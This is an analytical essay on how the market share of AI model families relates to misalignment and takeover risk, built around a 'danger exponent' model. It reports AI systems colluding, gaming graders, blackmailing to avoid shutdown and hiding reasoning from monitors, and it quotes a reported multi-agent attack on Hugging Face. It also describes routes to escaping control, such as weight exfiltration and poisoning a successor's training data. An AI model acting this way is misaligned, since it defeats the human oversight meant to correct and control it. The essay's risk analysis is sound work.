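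If copies of a model family behave alike, testing one provides information about all of them, and one correction can reach every customer. Dividing the work among ten families would require ten sets of tests. Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined frontier judges with small open ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. A group of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but its majority was right 93.3% of the time.

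The argument about exclusion doesn't apply to failures that have no fixed total. When one applicant loses a job, another gets it, but when ten banks stop making payments, nobody takes their place. Suppose each bank's model has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. The expected number of failures is 0.1 whether or not the banks share a model. If they use unrelated models, the chance that all ten fail together is negligible (0.01¹⁰). If they share one model, and its failures hit every bank at once, the chance is 1%. Hedden and Raghavan write mainly about hiring, where averages matter most, but a model family's footprint matters most in the rare months when many users fail together.

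### From shared errors to shared goals

A misaligned family gains an advantage if its copies pursue the same goal, but correlated errors are poor evidence that they do. If a thousand copies misread a tax rule in the same way, none of them tries to protect the mistake, and they stop making it once someone corrects the rule in their instructions.

Copies with a common goal might behave differently. One could weaken a monitoring program while another wins its users' trust and a third waits. In a study of correlated behaviour, these would look like three unrelated actions. Conversely, two models with different goals could give identical answers on every test if each had a reason to behave well while people were watching.

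Studies of errors bear on goals only indirectly. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of copies working on the same question were unrelated after allowing for the model's usual error on that question. The copies' shared fixed tendencies explained their similarity without any need for coordination. A goal stored in the weights would presumably also be shared by all copies, though different instructions might bring it out in some and suppress it in others.

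The case is weaker for sibling versions. Their errors are barely more alike than those of rivals, and whether they inherit a trait probably depends on how much of the earlier model the developer reuses. Rivals could separately acquire the same bad goal from similar training text or rewards, but choosing the same wrong exam answers is weak evidence that they have. Even copies with identical goals may not cooperate if each cares only about itself.

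To measure shared goals directly, researchers would have to give copies jobs that don't overlap, record where they depart from their instructions, and check whether those departures serve the same goal. Without such results for the families now in use, the assumption of a common goal is plausible for copies of one version, doubtful for a developer's whole range of models, and weak for rival families.

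## How a misaligned family's advantage depends on its share

If every copy in a model family had the same bad goal, the family's advantage would depend on how fast danger grows with its share of the work. When danger grows faster than the share, one large family is worse than several small ones that are each just as likely to be misaligned. When danger grows more slowly than the share, several small families are worse, because there are more chances that at least one is misaligned.

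### Why misaligned copies might act together

If training gives a version a bad goal, every instance of that version has it. A company with 10,000 employees can expect a few dishonest ones, each with their own reasons, but with 10,000 instances of one version, it is more likely that nearly all or nearly none are misaligned. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that agents trained in the same way may not fail independently, and may also be able to collude.

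These instances would also have access in many places. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Customers would already have given a misaligned family access, so it would not need to break in. Today's footprints are much smaller. Christiano thought that if every deep-learning system in use at the time of the talk had turned against people at once, people would probably have been fine.

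Many instances together could do things that one could not. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack divided into steps, each carried out by a different model that looks safe when tested alone. According to Christiano, one badly behaved system is not much of a problem in a world full of AI, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. That protection weakens as more of the other systems share its goal, and fails if they all do. The instances wouldn't have to be cleverer than people for this to matter, if enough of them had enough access.

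Christiano compares the timing of a rebellion by AI systems to that of a revolt or a coup. All the systems behave well while each expects the others to stay loyal, because rebelling is then a losing strategy. Rebelling becomes reasonable for all of them at about the same time, once each expects the others to join. A shock such as a war could trigger this change by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems would have to start it. Christiano calls these conclusions speculative and puts their likelihood in the tens of per cent.

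Joint action seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because identical copies don't always cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which copies of one model played a repeated game that set each player's interests against the group's. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Copies of Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Copies of GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and copies of Gemini were often below 60%. These are old models, and the game gave each copy a separate interest, which copies with a single shared goal would not have. The results are still some evidence that model families differ in their ability to act as a team.

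### The danger exponent

A simple formula can express how danger depends on share:

danger = c × x^η

Here x is the misaligned share of deployments, and c is the probability of a catastrophe if every deployment is misaligned. The danger exponent, η, sets the shape of the curve between x = 0 and x = 1. The table gives danger as a percentage of its maximum, c.

| Misaligned share | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
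|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling a family's share makes it four times as dangerous if the exponent is 2, but only about 40% more dangerous if the exponent is 0.5.

The calculations below are illustrations. Nobody knows how likely a family is to be misaligned, and the probability of 0.2 used here is invented. All results leave out c, so multiplying them by c gives a probability of catastrophe.

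If one family does all the work, x is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Raising 1 or 0 to any power changes nothing, so the expected danger is 0.20 whatever the exponent.

Now let two independent families each do half the work. Both are misaligned with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and exactly one is with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The expected danger is therefore

0.04 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5^η

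which is 0.12 when η is 2. The same method gives results for more families.

| Equal, independent families | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Ten | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Very many | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Going from one family to two raises the chance that at least one family is misaligned from 20% to 36%, and lowers the chance that all families are misaligned from 20% to 4%. The exponent η determines which change matters more, and the two cancel out when η is 1.

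The last row also describes one family whose copies each become misaligned separately, with probability 0.2. Comparing it with the first row isolates the effect of the common cause. At an exponent of 2, a shared fault is five times as dangerous as separate faults that affect the same number of copies on average, but at an exponent of 0.5 it is less than half as dangerous.

### Unequal shares and related families

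Real families have unequal shares, and their faults may be related. When η is 2, there is an exact result for this case. Write the misaligned share as

x = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + s₃m₃ + …

where s is a family's share, and m is 1 if that family is misaligned and 0 if it isn't. Squaring this produces a term for each family multiplied by itself and a term for each pair of different families. The single-family terms average p × s², where p is the probability of misalignment, so together they come to pH, where H is the concentration index. A pair adds to the danger only when both families are misaligned, which has probability p² + ρp(1 − p) if the correlation between them is ρ. Because all the shares add up to 1, the pairs have a total weight of 1 − H. The expected danger is therefore

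pH + [p² + ρp(1 − p)](1 − H)

Menlo Ventures' figures for shares of enterprise spending in late 2025 give an index of about 0.28. With p at 0.2, the expected danger is 0.085 if the families are independent and 0.142 if the correlation is 0.5.

The correlation between families, ρ, affects the danger more than the choice of market data does. The concentration indexes calculated from different measures of share ran from 0.16 to 0.35. If families are independent, the danger rises only from 0.066 to 0.096 across that range. Nobody has measured ρ for misalignment, but zero looks optimistic, since Ross and colleagues found that strong models from different companies behave more alike than weak models from the same company. If ρ is 0.5, the danger would be 0.12 even with the market divided among countless tiny families.

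The formula also assumes that misaligned families can combine their shares. If they never worked together, only the first term, pH, would remain, and the danger would be 0.056 whatever the correlation.

That first term is also where a particular family's share matters. A family with 40% of the market contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the index, and one with 21% contributes 0.044. The larger family has just under twice the smaller one's share but would be 3.6 times as dangerous if it were the only misaligned family.

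Banking regulators face a similar problem. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, point out that a bank lowers its own risk by spreading its investments, but when many banks spread theirs in the same way, several can become more likely to fail together. The economic damage tends to grow faster than the number of failures, as it does here when η is above 1. In the paper's models, the expected cost depends largely on how much risk the banks are exposed to and how much they differ from one another.

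Customers choosing an AI model could create the same dilemma. Suppose there are two independent families, one with a 15% chance of being misaligned and the other with a 20% chance. Each customer does best by choosing the first, but if they all do, the expected danger at an exponent of 2 is 0.15, compared with about 0.10 if they split evenly. At an exponent of 1 or below, the dilemma disappears and everyone should choose the safer family.

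### Bringing in total adoption

So far, the shares have been fractions of the work that AI does. To include functions that use no AI, we multiply the result by A^η, where A is total adoption. In the invented four-sector economy used earlier, adoption was 37.5%, so with η = 2 the danger falls from 0.085 to about 0.012. If adoption then doubled to 75% and every family kept its market share, the danger would quadruple to 0.048.

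This is consistent with the claim that a family's reach matters and the total amount of AI doesn't, because the two cases differ in who gains the new work. In the town with ten functions, family A served four of them both before and after a rival won the last two. A's contribution was (0.8 × 0.5)² = 0.16 before and (1.0 × 0.4)² = 0.16 after. The total danger rose only because the rival's footprint grew. When every family keeps its share of a growing market, the danger rises because all their footprints grow.

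### If copies don't act as a block

These calculations assume that either every copy in a misaligned family contributes to the danger or none does. A model published by Lo and Zhao in November 2026 shows how much can depend on this assumption. In it, AI instances in a lineage compete for resources over many cycles of training and deployment. In each cycle, an instance can either use some of its resources to do something useful for people, leaving less for making copies, or be self-directed and use everything to copy itself. Occasionally a shared failure stops the whole lineage, and people then prefer to restore the instances that helped them, so being useful gives an instance some protection against these failures.

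In the main version, each instance acts independently. If a shared failure has a 5% chance in each cycle, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, and people restore only the helpful instances, natural selection favours a lineage in which half the instances help (0.05 ÷ 0.10). The self-directed instances let the lineage grow in normal times, and it survives failures because people restore the helpful ones.

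An appendix covers the opposite case, where the whole lineage is either helpful or self-directed in any given cycle. Such a lineage can't spread its risk by mixing the two behaviours, so selection favours either full helpfulness or none, depending on how well the lineage can restore itself without people. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to the example above.

| Lineage's own restoration capacity, relative to people's | Helpful share if instances act independently | Helpful share if instances act together |
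|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 36% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% |

As restoration capacity grows, coordination at first makes the lineage more helpful, then much less. Independent instances become self-directed gradually, which would give people some warning and leave many helpful copies in place. Coordinated instances all become self-directed together when the capacity passes about 0.16. At a capacity of 0.20 and a danger exponent of 2, the independent lineage would have 48% of the maximum danger (0.69²) and the coordinated one 100%.

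A self-directed instance isn't necessarily misaligned in the full sense, because it may only neglect people without resisting them. Lo and Zhao also say that they have no series of real events for estimating how often shared failures happen, so the thresholds can't be used to predict when a real family might change. The model is more useful as a reason to doubt that warning signs would appear gradually. If copies act together, a family could look entirely helpful shortly before it stopped being helpful.

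### Critical mass or one well-placed copy

The exponent can be read as the number of posts that a misaligned family must hold at the same time. Suppose a bank uses one agent to move money and another to check for fraud, and a theft succeeds only if both are misaligned. If each post goes to a family at random, in proportion to market share, a family with 40% of the market holds both posts with probability 0.4² = 16%. For a plan that needs three posts, the probability is 0.4³ = 6.4%.

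The opposite case is a plan for which any one of several posts is enough. With ten such posts, a family with market share x has a 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ chance of holding at least one. The chance is 65% for a family with a tenth of the market and 99% for one with 40%. Although this curve is not exactly a power of x, it has the same shape as one with an exponent below 1, so most of the danger is already present at a small share and further growth adds little.

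Some harms need only one instance in the right position. An instance that works on a developer's own systems might copy the model's weights to a computer outside the developer's control. One that writes widely used software could plant a security weakness in it. Others could leak secrets, blackmail someone with private information, or corrupt the data or research that shapes later models. Contact between agents can also turn one bad copy into many. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

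Other considerations point to a high exponent, because a minority of honest copies can do much to stop the rest. An honest copy could report the signals that misaligned copies use to find each other. It could point out a hidden weakness in a program, which people can often confirm easily once they know where to look. It could do its best on a test that the others were deliberately failing. Even if two groups only accused each other, people would learn that at least one was lying. This all requires some copies to remain honest, which a common cause of misalignment makes less likely within one version.

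Experiments with groups of agents have found tipping points, at least for opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of one model in a group, gave them two opposing opinions and repeatedly asked a randomly chosen copy which it supported, after showing it what the others thought. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one S-shaped curve:

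P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

P is the chance that the copy supports the first opinion, and m is that opinion's current lead, from −1 to 1. The model's own preference is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. When β is large and h is small, the group has two stable states and can get stuck in the one its members wouldn't choose individually.

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On one question, 35 stubborn agents (41% of the total) turned a group of 50 ordinary agents. On a question about renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents (82% of the total) shifted the group only while they were present. A power of x fits this kind of result badly, since little changes below the threshold and almost everything changes above it.

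A threshold can make a large family's share matter a great deal. The next table again uses Menlo's market shares, with one company holding the remaining 12%. In it, each family is independently misaligned with probability 0.2, and misaligned families can combine.

| Share needed to succeed | Chance that misaligned families reach it |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 10% |
| 35% | 26% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 10% | 59% |

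The largest family has a 40% share, so it can pass a 35% threshold alone but needs a partner to pass 50%. If families couldn't combine, none could pass the 50% threshold, but there would still be a 20% chance of one passing the 35% threshold.

Measured thresholds should be treated with caution. *Indirect tipping* (2026) argues that the usual measure, the smallest minority that can overturn a convention directly, underestimates how vulnerable a group of agents is, because a smaller minority may be able to move the group to its preferred convention through an intermediate one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that both the strength and the form of group biases vary with the number of agents, so 10 misaligned copies among 100 may not have the same effect as 1,000 among 10,000.

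No single exponent is likely to fit every kind of harm. Theft, sabotage and leaks need few copies, so their exponent is probably below 1. Strategic advantage also requires keeping control while people and other AI systems resist, which means succeeding in many places at once, so its exponent is probably above 1. Theft could lead to strategic advantage, because a copy that stole the weights could run many more copies and increase x. A family's share of ordinary work is therefore a poor measure of danger unless the few posts with unusual access are counted separately.

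### Separation and permissions

One could object that the copies are isolated, since an instance at a bank can't talk to one at a ministry, and that most instances have no permission to do anything important.

An incident in July 2026 weakens the part about communication. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 found one another on a secret message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised themselves into a hierarchy. When the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its work to a successor that had more. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation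 of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes the agents as pursuing goals they could not have achieved individually.

These accounts rest partly on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done.

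The incident is good evidence that copies can get around a separation their developer intended. It also shows that copies can act together without all of them agreeing. Even if there were only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them and the 700 attackers were 3.5%. A small share was enough to break into one company, which suggests a low exponent for that kind of harm.

But it is weaker evidence about copies that work for different customers. The agents all ran in one developer's systems and had the same test to complete, so they shared an aim before they made contact. An agent that handles a bank's refunds and one that summarises a ministry's letters have no such common task, and may have no shared server on which to leave messages. If they shared a goal, they might not need to exchange messages. Copies that reason in the same way could each treat the same public event, such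 as a war, as the moment to act. How well they could do this without practice is unknown.

The point about permissions is stronger. The model family in the four-sector example was present in 16% of important functions but had authority in only 5.6%. At an exponent of 2, using the smaller figure for x reduces the calculated danger about eightfold. That is a good reason to use the action footprint in the formula instead of market share. The action footprint is still imperfect, because a copy without authority may persuade someone who has it.

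### Whether a large family is easier to catch

A family with many deployments also has more chances to be caught. If each of 1,000 deployments has a 0.1% chance of revealing its misalignment in some period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%. With ten deployments, the chance would be 1%. Since the copies' misalignment has a shared cause, one clear case would cast suspicion on all of them. On this argument, growth puts a misaligned family at greater risk.

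The calculation assumes that each copy makes mistakes independently. But copies that share a fault may also share the ability to recognise when misbehaviour would fail. In that case, none would give itself away before a good opportunity arose, and adding more copies would not make them easier to detect.

Christiano explains how training could produce this caution by accident. Suppose an AI system damages a server and its developer trains it not to do that again. The system may learn not to cause harm, or it may learn to cause harm only when nobody will be able to give it a bad score afterwards. Both lessons fit the training equally well, and Christiano says it is unclear which one a model would learn. If it learns the second, every small failure the developer corrects makes the remaining failures larger and rarer.

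In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 on documents that described how to manipulate AI evaluators, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer 4% of the time when told that another AI would score its reviews, and never when told that a human would. The model is old and its training had described the trick, so the 4% figure is weak evidence about current families. But the experiment shows that tests under one kind of supervision can miss behavior that appears under another.

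The July incident supports both sides. The agents were far from cautious. They left tens of thousands of messages, and investigators could reconstruct much of what they did. If misaligned copies behaved like that in ordinary use, a large family would probably not stay hidden for long. But Redwood Research notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack. Whether or not anyone had noticed those boards, the attack still happened. Lo and Zhao add that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

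None of the agents came forward either. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case, says that at least 20 of the roughly 1,200 asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating, and that three considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of them tried. This weakens the argument that an honest minority would expose a plot, at least when the minority are copies of the same model. Copies that disapprove may stay out of the plot without reporting it. Models from another family might be more willing to report what they saw, but this case provides no evidence on that because all the agents were OpenAI's.

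### Whether the developer could stop it

One advantage of concentration is that a single developer controls most of a closed family's copies, so it could withdraw or retrain them all at once. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two versions for every customer within hours. Nobody could do the same to a hundred unrelated small models.

In the formula, the ability to withdraw a family lowers c, the danger when everything is misaligned. If people had a three-in-four chance of stopping any attempt in time, the danger would fall to a quarter of its value at every share. At an exponent of 2, halving the family's share would have the same effect. But the chance of stopping an attempt probably depends on the share too, because withdrawing a family that a whole economy relies on would do more damage, so people would take longer to decide to do it. If the chance that withdrawal fails rises in proportion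 to x, danger grows as x^(η+1), which is a steeper rise with share.

In Lo and Zhao's model, reliable AI could also weaken people's ability to intervene. In one appendix, people can either keep skills that work without AI, which puts them at a disadvantage, or depend on it. Natural selection favours keeping those skills in a share of people equal to the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. In their example, the disadvantage is 30%, and 40% of people must stay independent to keep enough control over AI. That share survives only if the chance of a serious failure is at least 12% per generation. If failures are rarer, too many people lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. The model is highly simplified, and governments or companies could pay to keep those skills, as they do for other emergency preparation.

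Withdrawing a misaligned family may also fail to undo its influence on the remaining systems if they take their lead from one another. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, 35 stubborn agents changed a group's opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. No agent remembered the earlier rounds, but each saw a majority and joined it. The group did recover on the renewable energy question, though, and opinions in a small artificial group are very different from actions in an economy.

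Retraining has a different weakness because it can remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. In Lo and Zhao's own model, penalties produce genuine compliance only within a range. If they are too weak, an AI still gains by being self-directed, and if they are too strong, it gains more by looking compliant or escaping control.

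Withdrawal therefore works best against a family that people have already caught, that runs only on its developer's computers, and that customers can manage without for a few weeks. A larger share makes it harder for customers to manage without the family.

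## When total adoption or the developer's own use matters more

A family's footprint is a good guide to danger if a misaligned model can act only through the access its customers give it and no other family helps it. But people could lose influence to AI without any model being misaligned, or separate families could work together. A model could also do its damage inside the company that built it, or be capable enough to take access that nobody gave it.

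### Losing influence without a hostile model

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They first explain why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people, because firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want, and governments need those workers' taxes. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

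Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to firms that don't, so even a manager who would rather keep them faces pressure to replace them. As wages shrink, firms have less reason to make what people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. The companies that gain can spend their money influencing politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the process.

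In the milder version of this scenario, people stay rich while their say in decisions shrinks, and economic growth hides the loss. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if no family is dominant or hostile. In the invented town with ten functions, ten developers could each serve one function with a model that does exactly what its customer asks. No family's footprint would exceed 10%, yet the residents could lose their influence just as they would if one family served all ten. They might lose it faster, since competition pushes firms to replace people. Dividing the market among more suppliers could therefore reduce the danger from a misaligned family but leave gradual disempowerment unchanged or make it worse.

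Total adoption is only a crude measure of this danger, because it counts every function that uses any AI, while the argument depends on people becoming unnecessary. A doctor who consults a model still has a job, a wage and the power to refuse an instruction. In UK finance, most firms use AI but very few give their agents a high degree of autonomy, so adoption is far ahead of replacement. A better measure would be the share of work and decisions that could continue without people. Labour's share of national income is a rougher indicator, but governments already publish it. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has been stable in the United States for over a century, so a large fall would be informative.

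People can also have influence without working. Shareholders control companies that employ other people, and pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership of capital or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but still expect people to have less say in economic decisions. The disagreement is largely about whether voters would secure lasting rights to AI's profits while governments still needed their labour. The paper's argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how fast this would happen.

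The argument is compatible with the claim that a misaligned family's advantage depends on its own reach, because in this scenario no family needs to gain an advantage. But if the argument is right, a small footprint for every family wouldn't be enough to keep people in control. Gradual disempowerment would also make a later takeover by one family easier, since fewer people would hold jobs from which they could resist it.

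### When several families count as one

Model families that cooperate can combine their footprints. Menlo Ventures estimated that in late 2025, OpenAI and Google together had 48% of enterprise API spending, compared with Anthropic's 40%. If footprints followed spending, two smaller misaligned families could together have more reach than the largest one.

The families wouldn't need to share a goal, just as companies that fix prices still want each other's customers. But each family would have to expect to gain more from a joint attempt than from exposing the other, recognise that the other was willing, and have some reason to believe it would keep to the deal.

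*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 competed with other agents in a simulated vending business. Claude suggested common prices to its rivals on its own initiative, and later noted that the coordination had worked. Some of those rivals may have been copies of Claude, so the test is better evidence that competing agents can collude than that agents from different model families would.

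Fixing prices is also much easier than sharing control of a country. If one seller cuts its prices, the other can see this and retaliate the next day. A takeover might happen only once, and the stronger partner could then break its promise. Cooperation between families therefore seems less likely than cooperation between copies of one version, though it would be easier to arrange among three large families than among fifty small ones.

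Families could also become misaligned at the same time without any contact, because their developers rely on similar safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far the weaknesses of seven such methods overlap. Combining methods adds little protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

Three of the seven methods are cheap to add to current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. A variant uses another AI to do the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. By Dung and Mai's analysis, all three could fail under five of the seven conditions they consider:

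- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general.
- Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't fully consistent. In their summary table, they mark one method, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also compare methods rather than developers. Still, human feedback is a standard part of training at many companies, so a condition that makes it fail at one could make it fail at others.

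The effect could be large. Suppose three families each have a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the causes are unrelated, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are misaligned. If about half of each family's risk instead comes from one shared condition with a 10% chance of occurring, there is about a 10% chance that all three are misaligned.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found in 2025 that models from across the industry, including Claude, misbehaved in similar ways in staged scenarios, for example by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. This is evidence of a shared weakness but not of a shared goal, since two models that each act to keep themselves running might compete for the same computers.

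Model families that share a fault should therefore be grouped together when estimating how many systems could go wrong at once, but when estimating strategic advantage, only if they could also cooperate.

### Rival systems as a check

Having several families could also make people safer if honest models expose misaligned ones. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a paper that goes further. The paper argues mathematically that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI. It proposes many systems with different values, none of them dominant, that would counter one another's extremes.

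To test the idea, the researchers gave models different roles, such as prioritising human welfare or the environment, and tried to push them towards extreme positions on ethical questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but also hard to correct if they were already misaligned. Open models changed their views more easily and produced a wider range of opinions, which the researchers consider more resilient.

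This is weak evidence that rivals would stop a misaligned family. The models argued about ethics in roles the researchers had assigned, and none had to detect another's sabotage. Also, if a model is easy to influence, a misaligned model could persuade it as easily as an honest one could.

A model that checks another's work has to see that work, recognise a problem and have a way to report it. A bank's fraud checker can't flag a payment that the bank never shows it. Strong models from different companies also make many of the same errors, so the most capable checker may miss the same things as the model it checks. The checker could also be misaligned. In one case that Lynch and colleagues studied, a model mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, which is a serious fault in a model that reviews others.

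A model from a rival family is a weaker check on sabotage if the two families' faults are correlated. Suppose an aligned checker catches 90% of sabotage, a misaligned one catches none, and each family has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the families are independent, the checker catches 72% of a misaligned rival's sabotage on average (0.9 × 0.8). If the correlation between their faults is 0.5, the checker has a 60% chance of being misaligned when its rival is, so it catches only 36% on average (0.9 × 0.4). That is still useful, but people couldn't rely on it alone.

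### The developer's own use

A model that nobody outside its developer can buy has a market share of zero, so estimates based on customers miss all of its use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had such a model, which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call the developer's own use internal deployment, where only the organisation that developed a system can use it. The work can be unusually sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, making training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the developer's core systems. Models that do this work often have a lot of autonomy, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out,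 and their actions can directly affect later models.

A misaligned model inside the developer could alter some of the training data it prepares so that its successor will share its goals, then hide the change while helping to test the successor. Once the developer released the successor, customers would give it access when they updated. The original model might therefore reach all of them through one alteration, whereas a model working through a million customers would have to misuse each customer's permissions separately. A model inside the developer could also copy its own weights to an outside computer.

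Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concentrates on this kind of danger. It lists eight ways a model's sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. Six involve Anthropic's own research, code, training data or computers, and the other two involve rival AI developers and major governments. None specifically concerns a bank, a software company or a power grid.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's August report, explains that the company worries less about outsiders because they probably use the models less and more cautiously. That is plausible for Model 2 and Mythos 5, which few outsiders could use, but harder to accept for the whole Claude family, which outsiders use widely. Anthropic also acknowledged in February that it knew less about how others used its models than about its own use.

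The gap between internal and public models has since become a bigger concern. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models.

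The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that a model without customers can do harm outside the company that developed it. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. The agents attacked from OpenAI's own computers, so the models' market share did not affect the access they gained.

Withholding a model from the public reduces its footprint among customers but doesn't remove this danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that an unreleased model may never go through the outside tests and audits that accompany a release. Companies might also prefer to keep a model that speeds up AI research away from competitors, which would widen the gap further.

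One argument in favour of internal use is that a developer can monitor the models it uses itself more closely than those its customers use. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic expects a misbehaving model to make repeated attempts, often where the company is monitoring, so staff would probably catch at least one.

But that argument assumes models can't plan in secret. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If a model can recognise when nobody is watching, repeated attempts may not expose it. One attempt may also be enough, since a developer can't recall weights once they have left its computers.

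The developer's own use can also be part of a family's footprint instead of a rival measure. In the invented four-sector economy, the family's action footprint was 5.6%. Suppose AI development becomes a fifth sector and each sector gets a weight of 0.2. If 90% of the important functions in AI development use AI, all of those use this family, and it can act without approval in half of them, the new sector contributes 9 percentage points:

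0.2 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 9%

The original four sectors contribute 4.5 points at their reduced weights, bringing the total to 13.5%. Two-thirds of that total comes from inside AI companies. The figures are invented, but in this example a footprint that left out the developer could omit most of the danger.

Two recent laws could provide real figures on internal use, but they leave companies a lot of discretion. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting what internal models work on, what permissions they have and how much they contribute to research. An estimate of internal footprint would need roughly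 the same information.

### Capability in place of access

A sufficiently capable model might not need anyone to give it access to the systems it wanted. It could break into them, persuade people to help or design new weapons. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) similarly warns that a small group with exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's could seize power even if governments and armies had not widely deployed AI. The group could hack military robots that others had deployed, or secretly build its own. A misaligned model with the same abilities could presumably seize power in the same ways.

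The Hugging Face attack is a small example of capability replacing access, since the agents had no permission to enter the company's systems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

Prior access would still save a capable model time and lower its risk of being caught. Suppose a plan requires control of ten systems at once. One model starts with authority in none of them, and another starts with authority in four. Both have the same chance of taking over any system they lack, and the attempts are independent.

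| Chance of taking over each missing system | Success with no prior access | Success with four of the ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 53% |
| 99% | 90% | 94% |

Prior access adds almost nothing for the weakest model, 18 percentage points for a model with a 90% chance per system, and only 4 points for the strongest. Footprint therefore matters most for models that are capable enough to exploit their access but not to manage without it. Current models are probably in that range for hacking, though nobody has measured this for a plan as large as a takeover.

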